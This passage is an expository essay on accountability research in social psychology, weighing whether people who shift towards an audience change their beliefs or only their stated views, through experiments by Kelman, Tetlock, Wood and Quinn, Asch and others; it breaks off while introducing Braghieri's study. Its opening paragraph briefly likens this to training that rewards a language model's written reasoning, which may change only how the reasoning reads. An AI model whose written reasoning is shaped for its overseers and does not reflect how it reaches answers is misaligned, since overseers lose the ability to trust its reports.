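# Do accountable people change their minds or only what they say?

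## The question and what each answer predicts

In social psychology, accountability is the expectation that one will have to explain or justify one's views or decisions to a person or group, called the audience. People who know what their audience thinks often report views closer to it than they otherwise would. Psychologists have argued since the 1960s about whether these people change their minds or only what they say. Researchers who study language models, the AI systems that write text, have recently faced a similar question. Training that rewards a model for the reasoning it writes before its answer may change how the model reaches its answers, or only how the reasoning reads.

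In an experiment from the 1980s, the experimenter tells a student at the University of California that she will soon have to justify her opinion of the death penalty, on tape, to another student who holds consistently conservative views and favours capital punishment. She writes down her thoughts, then rates the death penalty on three seven-point scales (unfair to fair, foolish to wise, bad to good), knowing that her partner will see the ratings. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, put students in this position on four political issues and scored the answers so that 7 was the most liberal. Students who expected no conversation averaged 4.80 across the four issues, while those who expected to talk to the conservative student averaged 4.37.

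Such a student could give the same rating for either of two reasons. She may still hold the opinion she held that morning and have shaded her answer to avoid an awkward conversation. Or, while guessing what a conservative would say to her, she may have thought of two or three good arguments for executing murderers and been swayed by them.

If she shaded her answer, she was managing an impression. *Impression Management* (Leary and Kowalski, 1990) defines this as the process by which people try to control the impressions others form of them. It need not involve lying, or even attention. The paper points out that much of it is habit, as when an employee walking into the boss's office tucks in a shirt and smiles without noticing either. Public compliance is a change in what a person says but not in what she believes, while private acceptance is a change in what she believes when nobody is watching.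 Psychologists call the observed movement towards the audience a strategic attitude shift, a slightly misleading name because it also covers unplanned shifts.

To compare shifts measured on different scales, researchers use an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. The students' move towards the conservative has a d of about 0.6, calculated from the published statistics.

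### Kelman's four speakers

The later tests grew out of work that the social psychologist Herbert Kelman did in the 1950s. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) recalls that for his doctorate he gave seventh-grade pupils a message about comic books that contradicted their opinions, then asked them to write essays setting out their views. He strongly encouraged some pupils to support the message and offered them an attractive, certain reward for doing so. He gave others much more freedom. The pupils under pressure conformed most in their essays, but questionnaires taken before and after showed that the freer pupils changed their opinions more, even those who wrote against the message.

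Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, tested this contrast in an experiment. He asked whether a message had produced public conformity alone or private acceptance as well, and he thought nobody could predict people's later behavior without knowing which. The participants were Black first-year students at Morgan State College. Each heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The interviews differed in the speaker's source of influence over the listener. One speaker could supply or withhold things the students needed, which Kelman called means-control. Another was attractive, in the sense that students would want a continuing relationship with such a person. A third was credible, meaning expert and trustworthy. The fourth, for comparison, had little of any of these qualities.

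The students then filled in three questionnaires on the same subject. They believed the speaker would see their answers to the first. The second was anonymous, but the speaker was still fresh in their minds. They filled in the third later, when the speaker could not see their answers and nothing in the situation reminded them of the speaker.

Students who heard the powerful speaker changed their answers only on the questionnaire that speaker would see. Those who heard the attractive speaker still expressed their new view on the anonymous questionnaire, but not on the delayed one. Those who heard the credible speaker showed the change on all three. Kelman called these patterns compliance, identification and internalisation. Compliance is accepting influence to win a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval, and it depends on surveillance. Identification is accepting influence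 to maintain a relationship that is part of one's self-image, and it depends on having that relationship in mind. Internalisation is accepting influence because the new view fits one's own values, and it depends on neither condition.

This evidence is stronger than it may first appear. The same students answered all three questionnaires, and people tend to repeat answers they have just written down, so a drop from the first questionnaire to the second had to overcome that tendency. The change from the second to the third is harder to interpret, because the reminder of the speaker was removed and time also passed. But forgetting alone is a poor explanation for why the attractive speaker's influence faded, because the credible speaker's influence lasted over the same interval.

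The middle pattern deserves more attention than it usually gets. Kelman became dissatisfied with a simple division between public and private opinion after reading about religious conversion and "brainwashing", where people do seem to believe what they have adopted, but only while something external supports the belief. A student who fits this pattern will still express the belief when answering anonymously, because she sincerely holds it, but she will no longer hold it when asked in a setting where nothing reminds her of the speaker.

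Another experiment, from 1960, suggests a sign of real adoption other than persistence. Listeners heard a talk supporting a new science education programme. One version linked the programme to groups they admired and opposition to it to groups they disliked; another explained how the programme would serve the value of personal responsibility. Attitudes formed after hearing the second version depended less on a reminder of the speaker. They were also more flexible and complex, and listeners applied them more readily to other issues. A belief that someone has really adopted should connect with her other beliefs more than a stance she takes for an occasion.

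On Kelman's definitions, the shift by the student with the conservative partner looks like compliance, because as far as she knows the partner's only power over her is to approve or disapprove. Her shift should therefore vanish once the partner cannot see her answers. But that prediction assumes that people who shift in order to please never come to believe what they say. Kelman defined compliance by its motive, whereas the encyclopedia entry *Compliance and Conformity* notes that writers often use the word for conformity that is merely public, and the two usages agree only if that assumption holds. It held in one case, among the listeners to Kelman's powerful speaker. The student's case differs in an important way, because her partner has not argued for anything. She has only a description of the partner's views, so any persuasion before the conversation would have to come from her own thinking.

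### Three responses to having to answer for a view

The most influential account of when accountable people shift is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's social contingency model, set out in a 1985 essay that Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarises. Psychologists of judgment had tended to study people as isolated processors of information. Tetlock proposed studying them as politicians, who must account for their conduct and want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. He also assumed, as was common in psychology at the time, that people prefer the solution that takes the least effort. In his model, what people do depends on what they know about the audience and whether they have already taken a position.

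When accountable people know the audience's views and have no past commitment to protect, the easiest course is to adopt a position the audience will like. Tetlock called this the acceptability heuristic, and it produces strategic attitude shifts. When they don't know the audience's views, they may instead try to anticipate objections from several directions, which Tetlock called pre-emptive self-criticism. When they must answer for a position they have already taken, changing it would look weak, so they put most of their mental effort into finding reasons why they were right, which is called defensive bolstering.

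One of Tetlock's 1983 experiments shows the first two. It scored texts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, meaning how many sides of an issue a text recognises and how far it connects them. A bare statement that capital punishment is barbaric scores 1. A text that mentions both disgust at the crime and the danger of executing an innocent person, without relating them, scores 3. People who expected to answer to a known liberal or conservative shifted towards that person's position, and their thinking became no more complex. People who expected to answer to someone whose views they didn't know kept their position but wrote with more complexity. As an example of bolstering, Tetlock and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers put the most resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they faced a sceptical board.

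Accountability, then, can change how people reason as well as what they report, at least when they cannot guess what the audience wants to hear. It is less clear whether it changes belief when they can guess, because the model predicts when people will shift but not whether they change their beliefs or only what they say. Tetlock and colleagues, whose 1989 experiment tested all three predictions together, allowed that someone might move her public position towards a known audience and also work the audience's point of view into her private one. They described two routes to the same rating. She might copy the acceptable position almost automatically, or she might try to imagine how a conservative partner thinks, which brings conservative arguments to mind, and then infer her own opinion from those thoughts.

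Asking her which it was would not settle much. In an interview with Julie Beck, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock said that the phrase "strategic attitude shifting" makes the process sound more conscious than it sometimes is. People may drift unawares towards what they take to be the social centre of gravity, and at other times they move deliberately. He also described elastic-band shifts, in which people move towards the audience's position and snap back when the audience disappears. Whether a shift is deliberate does not show whether it is sincere. A person can slip into and out of agreement without noticing, or deliberately try to see her partner's side and come away convinced.

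### Four answers and their predictions

Social psychologists long inferred that people who expressed a view in public but dropped it in private had responded to pressure, while those who kept it in private had thought the matter through. Wood's (2000) review, *Attitude Change*, concluded that this rule is an unreliable guide to motive. Someone who wants to get on with a partner may look for arguments on the partner's side and remember those best. Her motive is social, but the opinion she forms from these one-sided arguments may last well after the partner has gone. What people say in private is therefore better evidence of whether they changed their minds than of why.

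Four different accounts could explain the student's rating. In the first, presentation only, she adjusted the rating but her belief did not change. In the second, persuasion by her own preparation, she changed her mind while preparing for the conversation, before she had said anything to anyone.

In the third account, the student shades her rating for her partner's benefit and then comes to believe it. Wood describes a similar effect in an experiment by Kassin and Kiechel, in which a researcher falsely accused participants of a negligent act while they were typing data into a computer. Those who had been typing fast could not be sure of their innocence, and they confessed when a witness spoke against them. In a later discussion, more than half said they had done it, and over a third invented details to match. Wood also notes that public statements people make with little choice, or for a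 large reward, do not change their private attitudes, which fits what Kelman found with the comic books. A student who feels that she chose her own rating is therefore more likely to come to believe it than one who feels cornered.

The fourth account is a mixture, with some of the shift presentation and some of it belief.

All four answers predict the same rating on the day. Their predictions differ when the experimenter cancels the discussion, someone asks the question again in private, or time passes.

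| What happened to the student | The discussion is cancelled | The question is repeated in private | Time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation only | She goes back to her old view | She answers like students who never expected a discussion | No shift remains |
| Persuasion by her own preparation | The shift stays, if she had already prepared | The shift appears in full, even if she never gave a public answer | The shift lasts about as well as any other new opinion |
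| Presentation first, belief later | The shift stays if she had already given her answer; otherwise there is none to keep | The shift appears only if a public answer came first | The shift lasts, if belief has had time to follow |
| A mixture | She goes part of the way back | The shift is smaller than in public | Part of the shift disappears with the audience and the rest behaves like belief |

Every cell assumes a comparison with similar students who never expected to discuss anything. Without that comparison group, an experimenter cannot tell a lasting shift from an opinion the students already held.

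The second and third accounts differ only in the role of a first public answer. Researchers cannot distinguish between them by asking everyone in public and then again in private. This design is also weak because a person may repeat her first answer simply because she remembers it or dislikes contradicting herself. Psychologists call the effect of a first, public answer on a later, private one carry-over. It can turn into belief, as it seems to have done for some of the people who confessed, but it can also just look like belief for the length of the experiment.

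The predictions for presentation also depend on what the student believes about her situation. If she suspects that the discussion may go ahead after all, or that the experimenter can trace an anonymous form, she has good reason to stick to her answer, and her caution will look like conviction. Even in private, she may still have an audience in mind. Wood cites an experiment by Baldwin and Holmes in which women thought about two older relatives and then read sexually explicit material in what seemed an unrelated study. The women reported not liking it much, even though the relatives were not present.

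A shift that vanishes is also ambiguous. She may have been pretending. She may instead have sincerely changed her mind for a while, either because a few conservative arguments were vivid while she prepared and had faded by the following week, or in the way that people did after hearing Kelman's attractive speaker. Delay alone cannot separate these explanations, though asking her again in private right after she answers in public would help. Some psychologists have doubted that any experiment can fully separate presentation from a change of mind.

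The mixture is the hardest account to refute because almost any partial result fits it. If a group's average opinion moves halfway back to where it started when the discussion is cancelled, each student may have half believed what she wrote, or half the students may have believed it entirely and the others not at all. The group average is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires before-and-after answers from the same students.

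## Experiments that cancel the expected discussion

The student who rated the death penalty for her conservative partner still expected to meet that partner. If she had changed only what she said, she would lose her reason for doing so once the experimenter cancelled the meeting. Several teams of social psychologists tested people by cancelling an expected discussion in the 1970s and 1980s.

In its simplest form, the experiment has three groups, and everyone gives an opinion on the same issue. People in the first group expect nothing further. The experimenter tells the second group that they are about to discuss the issue with someone who disagrees with them, or to hear a speech against their view, and asks for their opinion before that happens. The third group hears the same announcement but gives their opinion only after being told that the discussion or speech is off. The difference between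 the first and second groups is the shift that the expectation produced, and the difference between the first and third is the shift that remains after the cancellation. If none remains, psychologists call the shift elastic and usually conclude that people were trying to make a good impression and had not changed their minds.

People in the third group have not yet told anyone their opinion, so the shift cannot persist through carry-over from an earlier answer. They also know as much about the other side's position as people in the second group do. But the design cannot test whether people shade an answer first and come to believe it later, because nobody in the third group has shaded an answer yet.

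### What survives a cancellation

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, included these experiments in a meta-analysis of forewarning, which means telling people that someone is about to try to persuade them. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Wood and Quinn expressed each result as an effect size, d, which is positive when people moved towards the other side.

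McGuire and Millman (1965) ran the oldest of these experiments. They warned people of messages on general social and political questions, such as how hard it would be to find a cure for cancer, and stressed how persuasive the source was. Warned people moved slightly towards the message (d = 0.24, with 96 people on each side of the comparison). Wood and Quinn list this figure among the results for cancelled messages but also describe it as a shift by people who still expected to read one, so it is doubtful evidence about cancellation.

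Robert Cialdini and colleagues ran two experiments in which the expected opponent was a peer. The 1973 experiment had 34 people who still expected the discussion and 34 whose discussion had been cancelled. The 1976 experiment had 39 high school girls in each condition, who gave opinions on matters such as whether to wait a year after leaving school before marrying. Petty's 1977 experiment also used a peer, with 38 people in each condition and an issue that affected them directly.

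In other studies, the expected message came from an expert. In two experiments published in 1976, Hass and Mann announced an expert's speech on a factual question and described it as highly persuasive. In the first, 14 people expected the speech and 28 learned that it was cancelled. In the second, 30 expected it and 45 learned that it was cancelled. McFarland and colleagues announced a similar expert message in 1984, which 20 people expected and 18 learned was cancelled.

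The table gives each result with its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. The last column is the shift after cancellation divided by the shift before cancellation.

| Experiment | Other side | Shift while people expected it | Shift after cancellation | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hass and Mann, first | Expert | 1.01 (0.22 to 1.80) | 0.49 (−0.16 to 1.14) | 49% |
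| Hass and Mann, second | Expert | 1.16 (0.62 to 1.71) | 0.57 (−0.02 to 1.17) | 49% |
| McFarland and colleagues | Expert | 0.53 (−0.01 to 1.08) | 0.11 (−0.45 to 0.67) | 21% |
| Cialdini and colleagues, 1973 | Peer | 0.19 (−0.29 to 0.66) | −0.15 (−0.60 to 0.30) | None |
| Cialdini and colleagues, 1976 | Peer | −0.02 (−0.46 to 0.42) | −0.15 (−0.59 to 0.30) | No shift to lose |
| Petty | Peer | −0.27 (−0.73 to 0.18) | −0.36 (−0.82 to 0.09) | No shift to lose |

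After the cancellation, Hass and Mann's participants kept about half of their shift, and McFarland and colleagues' participants kept about a fifth. In the 1973 peer experiment, people who learned of the cancellation ended up slightly further from the peer's position than people who had never expected to hear from a peer.

The average of −0.02 in the 1976 experiment combines two opposite shifts. Girls who cared about the issue moved away from the peer's view (−0.31), and girls who cared less moved towards it (0.29). After cancellation the average was −0.15, which is about what would result if the girls who cared less had returned to their old views and the girls who cared more had kept their new ones. But other combinations would give the same average, and the meta-analysis does not report the two groups separately after cancellation.

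Each of these experiments is too small to show much on its own. Every interval after cancellation includes zero, so the shift may have vanished in each case. But in all four experiments where people had moved towards the other side, the interval also includes the full shift measured beforehand. In Hass and Mann's first experiment, for example, the original shift was 1.01, and the data fit anything from a small movement away from the expert to a shift of 1.14, so elasticity could be total or absent. Both of their experiments came out at 49 per cent, but that is largely luck.

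Wood and Quinn pooled the seven results that they classed as cancellations and found an average shift of 0.08 (interval −0.09 to 0.25). The average was 0.37 (0.28 to 0.46) across 20 experiments in which people still expected the message. Chance would not easily produce a difference this large, and Wood and Quinn concluded that the agreement lasted only as long as people expected the message.

However, most of those 20 experiments never cancelled the discussion, so the comparison mixes different speakers and topics. A fairer comparison uses only the six experiments in the table, which measured shifts both before and after cancellation. Weighted by precision, as in the meta-analysis, these shifts average 0.30 before cancellation and almost exactly zero after it. This calculation also leaves out McGuire and Millman's doubtful figure, which carries about a third of the weight in the published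 average. On this evidence, the typical shift does disappear, although with so few people the drop of 0.30 only just exceeds what chance could explain.

The average of zero combines different results for experts and peers. After cancellation, the three expert experiments together still show a shift of 0.37 towards the expert, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.72, while the three peer experiments average −0.22. This contrast deserves some caution because the experiments were not designed to test it, but it does not fit the view that all anticipatory shifts are elastic. People who had moved a long way towards an expert probably kept some of that shift, whereas those who expected to talk to a peer, as the student did, had moved little to begin with.

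### Why people shift before hearing an argument

Researchers have proposed several motives for moving towards a speaker who has not yet spoken, and what it means when the shift vanishes depends on the motive. Cialdini and colleagues thought that people want to look reasonable. Someone who expects to face an opponent can move to the middle of the scale, where her position is easy to defend and makes her seem open-minded. On this account, she isn't agreeing with her opponent. Moderation and agreement are hard to tell apart in these experiments because the opponent was always on the other side of the neutral point, so moving to the middle also meant moving towards the opponent.

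One way to separate moderation from agreement is to announce the topic without the speaker's position. People can still moderate their views, but they can't shift toward a position they don't know. In three such experiments, including one by Tetlock from 1983, Wood and Quinn found an average shift of only 0.11 and concluded that the usual shift is agreement. But the interval runs from −0.25 to 0.46, so a moderating shift as large as the overall average of 0.37 remains possible. Wood and Quinn also excluded a condition from a 1975 experiment by Hass in which people knew only the topic and shifted by 1.32. They excluded it because Hass had told participants to expect a highly persuasive message, which suggested that someone would argue against them. The evidence against moderation depends partly on that exclusion.

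There is also some evidence that people who expect to speak become more moderate. Wood and Quinn cite Johnson and Eagly's earlier synthesis of five studies in which participants expected to state their opinions to others whose views they did not know. These participants moved towards the middle.

McGuire and Millman proposed a more private motive, the wish not to feel gullible. A person who expects a powerful speech may suspect it will persuade her. If she moves towards the speaker's view beforehand, she can tell herself she held it all along. They recognised that this could also protect her reputation, but emphasised her opinion of herself.

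Cooper and Jones (1970), in *Self-esteem and consistency as determinants of anticipatory opinion change*, tested the self-esteem explanation against one based on consistency. They first repeated and extended an experiment by Papageorgis that had seemed to favour consistency, and concluded that its method had produced that result. The results of their second experiment supported the self-esteem explanation. They also suggested that a warning does not change people's opinions in advance when the situation gives them no reason to think about their self-esteem.

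The pooled results mostly fit the idea that people shift to avoid feeling gullible, since an expert with a record of convincing people is the speaker most likely to make a listener feel that way. People moved much further towards experts (an average shift of 0.71 across 12 experiments) than towards peers (−0.04 across three). They also moved further when they heard that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive (0.88) than when only the experimenter said it was persuasive (0.34).

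The average shift was larger on factual questions (0.78) than on matters of preference (0.30), contrary to McGuire and Millman's prediction. They expected less movement on factual questions because a person who gives way to facts can call herself open-minded and has no need to agree early. However, experiments on factual questions also tended to use experts and persuasive messages, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the question itself.

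People may also have been persuaded in advance, because an expert's disagreement on a factual question is a reason to doubt your own view, whether or not you will ever hear the speech. Hass and Mann tested this by telling some participants that an expert's persuasive speech existed without leading them to expect to hear it. Those participants did not change their opinions significantly, and Cooper and Jones found a similar result in a similar group. Knowing what the expert thought was apparently not enough, but these groups were small, and neither report gave enough data for Wood and Quinn to calculate how large a change might have gone undetected.

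People might instead have persuaded themselves while waiting, as the student may have done when she imagined her partner's arguments. If so, distracting them should have reduced the shift. Two experiments gave people an unrelated task, such as arithmetic, between the warning and the opinion question, and the average shift was 0.60, no smaller than usual. In Petty's experiment, people left to think moved away from the peer's position (−0.27), while distracted people moved towards it (0.34). In these experiments, then, people did not need to think about the issue in order to agree, and thinking seems to have strengthened their resistance on an issue that mattered to them.

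A person who wants to look reasonable needs an observer, whereas one who wants to avoid feeling gullible may shift their opinion even when answering a questionnaire alone. Wood and Quinn therefore compared experiments in which people expected to discuss or defend their opinions with those in which they expected only to record them privately. The average shift was −0.14 in the public experiments and 0.40 in the private ones, which goes against the idea that people were performing for others.

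This comparison is weak because only two experiments counted as public, against 16 private ones. The only pair in the published table that yields that average is Petty's experiment and the 1976 experiment by Cialdini and colleagues. Petty chose an issue with direct consequences for the participants, and about half of the schoolgirls in the other experiment cared strongly about theirs. People tend to hold firm on such issues, with or without an observer. The same two experiments supply most of the evidence that peers produce no shift, so that finding has the same weakness. This may help to explain why the shift with peers averaged −0.04 here, while the students in Tetlock's 1989 experiment, who discussed political questions with no immediate effect on their own lives, moved about 0.6 towards a fellow student.

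Better evidence comes from two experiments, by Deaux (1968) and by Cialdini and colleagues (1973), which Wood and Quinn left out of this comparison because each had both public and private conditions. The average shift was 0.87 among people who expected an immediate discussion with an opponent on an issue that did not affect them much, and 0.29 among people who would give their later opinions in private. The difference just misses statistical significance (p = 0.08), but an audience does seem to matter in these conditions, which are the ones that most resemble accountability. The results also suggest that the 0.19 figure for the 1973 experiment is too low for present purposes, because it appears to average people who expected to discuss the issue with people who did not.

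Most research on forewarning is therefore only loosely related to research on accountability. Its participants typically expect to listen to an expert and then fill in a form, and they never have to justify anything. Conclusions about the size of the shift or how fast it disappears may not hold for someone preparing to defend her opinion to a person who disagrees.

### Other reasons for a shift to vanish

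When a shift in opinion disappears after a meeting is cancelled, researchers usually conclude that people had changed only what they said, because they no longer need to perform but have no reason to change a sincere belief. Wood and Quinn add that a cancellation might even have strengthened the shift if people had been trying to reach an accurate view, since it reminds them of the message and the expert behind it.

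But a shift that disappears can also have been sincere, as it seems to have been among the people who heard Kelman's attractive speaker. If the student kept a conservative argument in mind only because she expected the conversation, her old opinion would return once it was cancelled. Her results would then look the same as those of a student who had adjusted her answer to please.

That explanation is unlikely for most of the people in these experiments. In six of the seven cancellation results, the researchers allowed no delay between the warning and the opinion question, so participants had little time to find new arguments or be persuaded by them. The experiments with distraction also suggest that the shifts didn't depend on argument.

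These experiments also show little about accountable people in general, because they gave people almost no chance to prepare and so barely tested whether an opinion formed in preparation survives the cancellation. Tetlock's students, by contrast, wrote down their thoughts about each issue before they rated it. To find out whether preparation changes minds, an experimenter would have to give people several minutes to prepare for an opponent and only then cancel the discussion. Petty allowed a few minutes, but the issue he chose moved people's opinions away from the peer's, so there was no agreement to test.

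People can also move towards a speaker's position, and back again, to protect their self-esteem. If McGuire and Millman are right, a person agrees early so that she won't feel gullible later, and she can do this on a form that no audience will read. When the speech is cancelled, the threat disappears and she returns to her old opinion. Her shift is elastic, but it isn't public compliance. Wood and Quinn suspect that she wouldn't know she was doing this, since it would hardly protect her self-esteem if she did. They had to infer the motive from the pattern of results, because few of the researchers had measured what participants were worried about.

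The opposite mistake is also possible, because a shift may last for reasons that have little to do with conviction. *The Transmitter-Persistence Effect*, an experiment in *Psychological Science*, re-examined a finding by Boninger and colleagues that people hold on to a new attitude for longer if they expect to pass the message on. The effect appeared only among people who prepared to pass the message on and were then denied the chance. The paper's explanation is that people keep thinking about an unfinished task. Unlike participants in the cancellation experiments, these people had already heard a persuasive message, but the result suggests that calling off a task people have prepared for can itself make an opinion last. This could explain some of the shift that remained in Hass and Mann's experiments.

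After the cancellation, Hass and Mann's participants were in almost the same position as the group who knew of the speech but never expected to hear it, since both groups knew the expert's view and neither was going to face the expert. Yet people who had once expected the speech stayed about half a standard deviation closer to the expert's view than the controls, while those who had only heard of it did not shift significantly. If the difference is real, briefly expecting the speech had an effect that outlasted the expectation, and knowing about the speech did not have the same effect. That fits a change in both what people said and what they believed better than a change only in what they said.

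An expectation also ends when the speech takes place, so opinions measured afterwards give another test of whether the early agreement was real. If warned people have already moved towards the speaker's view, they should finish at least as close to it as people who hear the same speech without warning. McGuire and Millman found no difference between the two groups after the message (d = 0.00), so the early difference had disappeared. Across 17 experiments that measured opinions after the message, Wood and Quinn found that warned people finished further from the speaker's view than unwarned people (average −0.38). The warning seems to have made them listen more critically, despite any early agreement.

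This supports the view that agreement before a speech is usually shallow, but it cannot show whether people believed what they said when they said it. Cancelling the discussion always leaves that question open, because it simultaneously removes the listener's reason to perform and her reason to keep thinking about the other side. To separate the two, an experimenter has to keep the discussion scheduled and ask for an answer that the partner will never see.

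## Experiments that compare public and private answers

In a private re-test, the experimenter asks the student who has just rated the death penalty to rate it again on a form that her partner won't see. The experimenter can instead ask a different student, who expects the same conversation but knows from the start that her partner won't see her rating.

The re-test tracks each person's answer, but the answer on the first form may influence the answer on the second. A separate private group avoids this problem because its students have no public answer to remember. However, the experimenter can then compare only group averages, not the same person's public and private answers.

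When separate groups give the public and private answers, the result also depends on what the private group expects to happen. Tetlock's students averaged 4.80 when they expected no conversation and 4.37 when they expected one with a conservative who would see their ratings. If a third group had expected the conversation but rated the issue in secret, and had averaged 4.60, then 0.20 of the 0.43 shift would have occurred in private and the other 0.23 only when the partner would see the ratings. An experimenter who instead used the students expecting no conversation as the "private" group would find a gap of 0.43 and might attribute all of it to pretence.

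### Views adopted to please a partner

Two studies in *Getting at the Truth or Getting Along* (Chen, Shechter and Chaiken, 1996) point against the classic view that a private re-test should expose people who agree with someone just to be agreeable. Participants expected to discuss an issue with a partner who they believed was either for or against it. Some had the goal of a pleasant conversation, and others wanted to reach an accurate opinion. In both studies, people who wanted a pleasant conversation were more likely to report attitudes on the partner's side. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a mental shortcut, "go along to get along", which closely resembles Tetlock's acceptability heuristic.

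In the second study, the shortcut also affected people's slower thinking. Those who wanted to get along thought the issue through, but they favoured the partner's side while doing so, and their final opinions did too. Those who wanted to be accurate treated the two sides fairly evenly and reached opinions that didn't depend on what the partner thought. In Tetlock's model, people agree with a known audience to save effort, but the people in this study who wanted to get along agreed even though they had made the effort to think.

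In an experiment that Wood describes, Lundgren and Prislin (1998) compared how three goals affected what people chose to read, what they thought and what attitudes they reported. Agrawal and Maheswaran (2005), in *Motivated Reasoning in Outcome Bias Effects*, define these goals as finding out whether an attitude is valid, expressing attitudes that serve social ends, and holding on to existing beliefs. Participants who wanted to be accurate picked arguments from both sides, had fairly balanced thoughts and reported roughly neutral attitudes. Those who wanted to impress a partner picked arguments that agreed with the partner's supposed view, and their thoughts and attitudes leaned the same way. Those who wanted to defend their own position read arguments in its favour and became more extreme. A statistical analysis suggested that the goals affected attitudes at least partly through people's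 thoughts.

In both teams' experiments, participants first told the supposed partner their attitudes and later gave their judgments again in private. Their shifts persisted, and people who had wanted to please the partner moved back no more than people who had wanted to be accurate. Wood found this especially impressive because the classic theories of influence predicted the opposite.

The result counts against the idea that these people were only performing, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Everyone had answered in public first. If people tend to repeat themselves, both the pleasers and the truth-seekers would have given the same answers again in private, whatever they believed, so comparing the two groups does not rule out carry-over. The experiments had no group who wanted to please, read the same one-sided arguments and answered only in private. Wood also describes the second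 answers simply as private, which could mean different things. A participant who still expected the conversation, for example, would have a practical reason to keep her opinion ready for it.

However, public answers don't always carry over to private ones. Kelman's students also answered in public first, and those who had heard the powerful speaker dropped the speaker's view when they filled out an anonymous form. One plausible explanation is that they had yielded to someone who controlled things they needed, while Lundgren and Prislin's participants had chosen their own reading. A person who has read only one side still has that side's evidence in mind when she answers privately.

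Walther, Van Der Heide, Tong and colleagues (2010) found something similar in online chat. They asked people to try to make a chat partner like or dislike them, and this goal affected what people looked up, what they said and their own attitudes to the topic. Those who wanted to be disliked used the web more to prepare, presumably because arguing with someone takes more information than agreeing.

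### Hidden answers in conformity experiments

The largest body of evidence from separate groups comes from a task that doesn't involve opinions. In psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, several people working for the experimenter all gave the same wrong answer about which of three lines matched a fourth in length, and then the participant answered. People who do the task alone make almost no mistakes.

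Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments of this type from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. On average, people went along with the majority on 29 per cent of the trials where it was wrong. In 119 of the experiments, participants believed that the majority would learn their answers, and in the other 14 they believed it would not. Conformity did not differ significantly between the two kinds of experiment, although Bond and Smith had expected less of it when answers were hidden, since the majority could not then mock or reject anyone who disagreed. Among the 97 American experiments, the difference was almost exactly zero (−0.009) after Bond and Smith allowed for other features, such as the size of the majority. Textbooks such as Macmillan's *Conformity* still list having to answer in front of the group among the things that make people conform.

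Wood, who counts only the American experiments, took this as evidence that the wish to fit in affects private answers as well as public ones. The evidence is weaker than one would expect from 133 experiments. Only two of the reports varied who would see the answers within a single study. The rest of the comparison is between different laboratories, which also differed in other ways, and the statistical model fitted the full set of experiments badly. In a footnote, Bond and Smith report a model that fitted well, which used only experiments with Asch's 1956 lines and left out four outliers. In that model, people conformed significantly less when their answers were private.

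In *Group Size and Conformity*, Bond (2005) analysed 125 experiments, most of them the same ones as above. He separated face-to-face groups from those in which participants sat in booths and saw the others' supposed answers on a panel. The table gives the average effect for each size of majority that had both public and private answers, leaving out experiments with only one other person. The effects are like d, but are divided by the spread among the people under pressure. The number of experiments is in brackets.

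| Setting | Size of majority | Majority sees the answer | Majority doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 3 | 0.86 (25) | 1.47 (2) |
| Face to face | 8 | 1.19 (18) | 0.75 (1) |
| Booths | 2 | 0.81 (3) | 0.66 (1) |
| Booths | 3 | 0.99 (17) | 0.99 (5) |
| Booths | 4 | 0.94 (5) | 1.24 (1) |
| Booths | 5 | 0.49 (1) | 0.95 (1) |
| Booths | 6 | 1.19 (2) | 1.31 (1) |

Only one row has more than two experiments with hidden answers, and in that row the public and private averages are identical. In the other rows, sometimes the public average is higher and sometimes the private one is. Bond thought that a larger majority might make people suspicious, or make them resent the pressure and rebel in private, but four face-to-face experiments are too few to settle that. An experiment by Insko and colleagues (1985), which Bond also reviews, is more informative because one laboratory ran all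 of it. They collected public and private judgments of colour from 203 students and found that raising the majority from one person to four affected public answers more than private ones. An audience therefore seems to strengthen the effect of a larger majority, even if the pooled figures don't show it.

These results can't be applied directly to accountability. Lines have a true length, so when several people agree on it, their agreement is evidence that they are right. Someone who gives the group's answer even in private may doubt her own eyes. The conservative partner gives the student no comparable reason to doubt her view of the death penalty. Asch's participants also didn't have to justify their answers. Bond and Smith continued to describe conformity in these experiments as mostly compliance, though their own comparison does little to support that view.

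### Direct and indirect questions

Researchers can also reduce an audience's effect on answers by asking about something the person doesn't connect with the audience. Wood and colleagues (1994) meta-analyzed a separate set of 97 experiments in which people heard the views of a small minority. As Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996) recall in *Self definition defensive processing and influence*, people seemed to want to distance themselves from minorities and side with majorities. The minority had about as much influence on private answers as on public ones. If people had resisted it in public because they feared embarrassment, they should have been more open to it in private.

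How directly the researchers asked did make a difference. A direct question concerns the issue the minority spoke about, so the person knows that her answer may put her on the minority's side. An indirect question might concern a loosely related issue, where she is less likely to notice this. People agreed with the minority less on direct questions than on indirect ones, even when nobody else could see their answers. Wood concluded that people resisted agreeing because they themselves would know they had sided with a deviant group.

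In Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), a person working for the experimenter judged the colour of slides. Participants then reported the colour of each slide and the colour of the after-image they saw on a white screen once the slide was gone. The after-image question was unusually indirect, because few people know which after-image goes with which colour and so they can hardly adjust their answers to agree or disagree with anyone. Moscovici and Personnaz reported that a minority changed people's after-image judgments, and did so more when its representative was absent. The experiment is more useful as an illustration of the method than as proof of the effect.

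The method would suit the student with the conservative partner. An experimenter could ask her about parole or the length of prison sentences instead of asking about the death penalty again. A change in her views on those topics would be hard to explain as courtesy, because her partner had asked about neither. She would also have no earlier rating to repeat. Finding no change would be less informative, because many people's views on punishment are so loosely connected that one can change without the others.

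### What students say about sensitive issues

In *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (2021), the economist Luca Braghieri applied the separate-groups design to opinions that people may have good reason to hide. Braghieri asked students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to rate from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with statements on topics such as removing Confederate statues, trigger warnings in class and reparations for slavery. Braghieri assured one group that their answers would stay anonymous and hinted to the other that fellow students might see their answers with their names.

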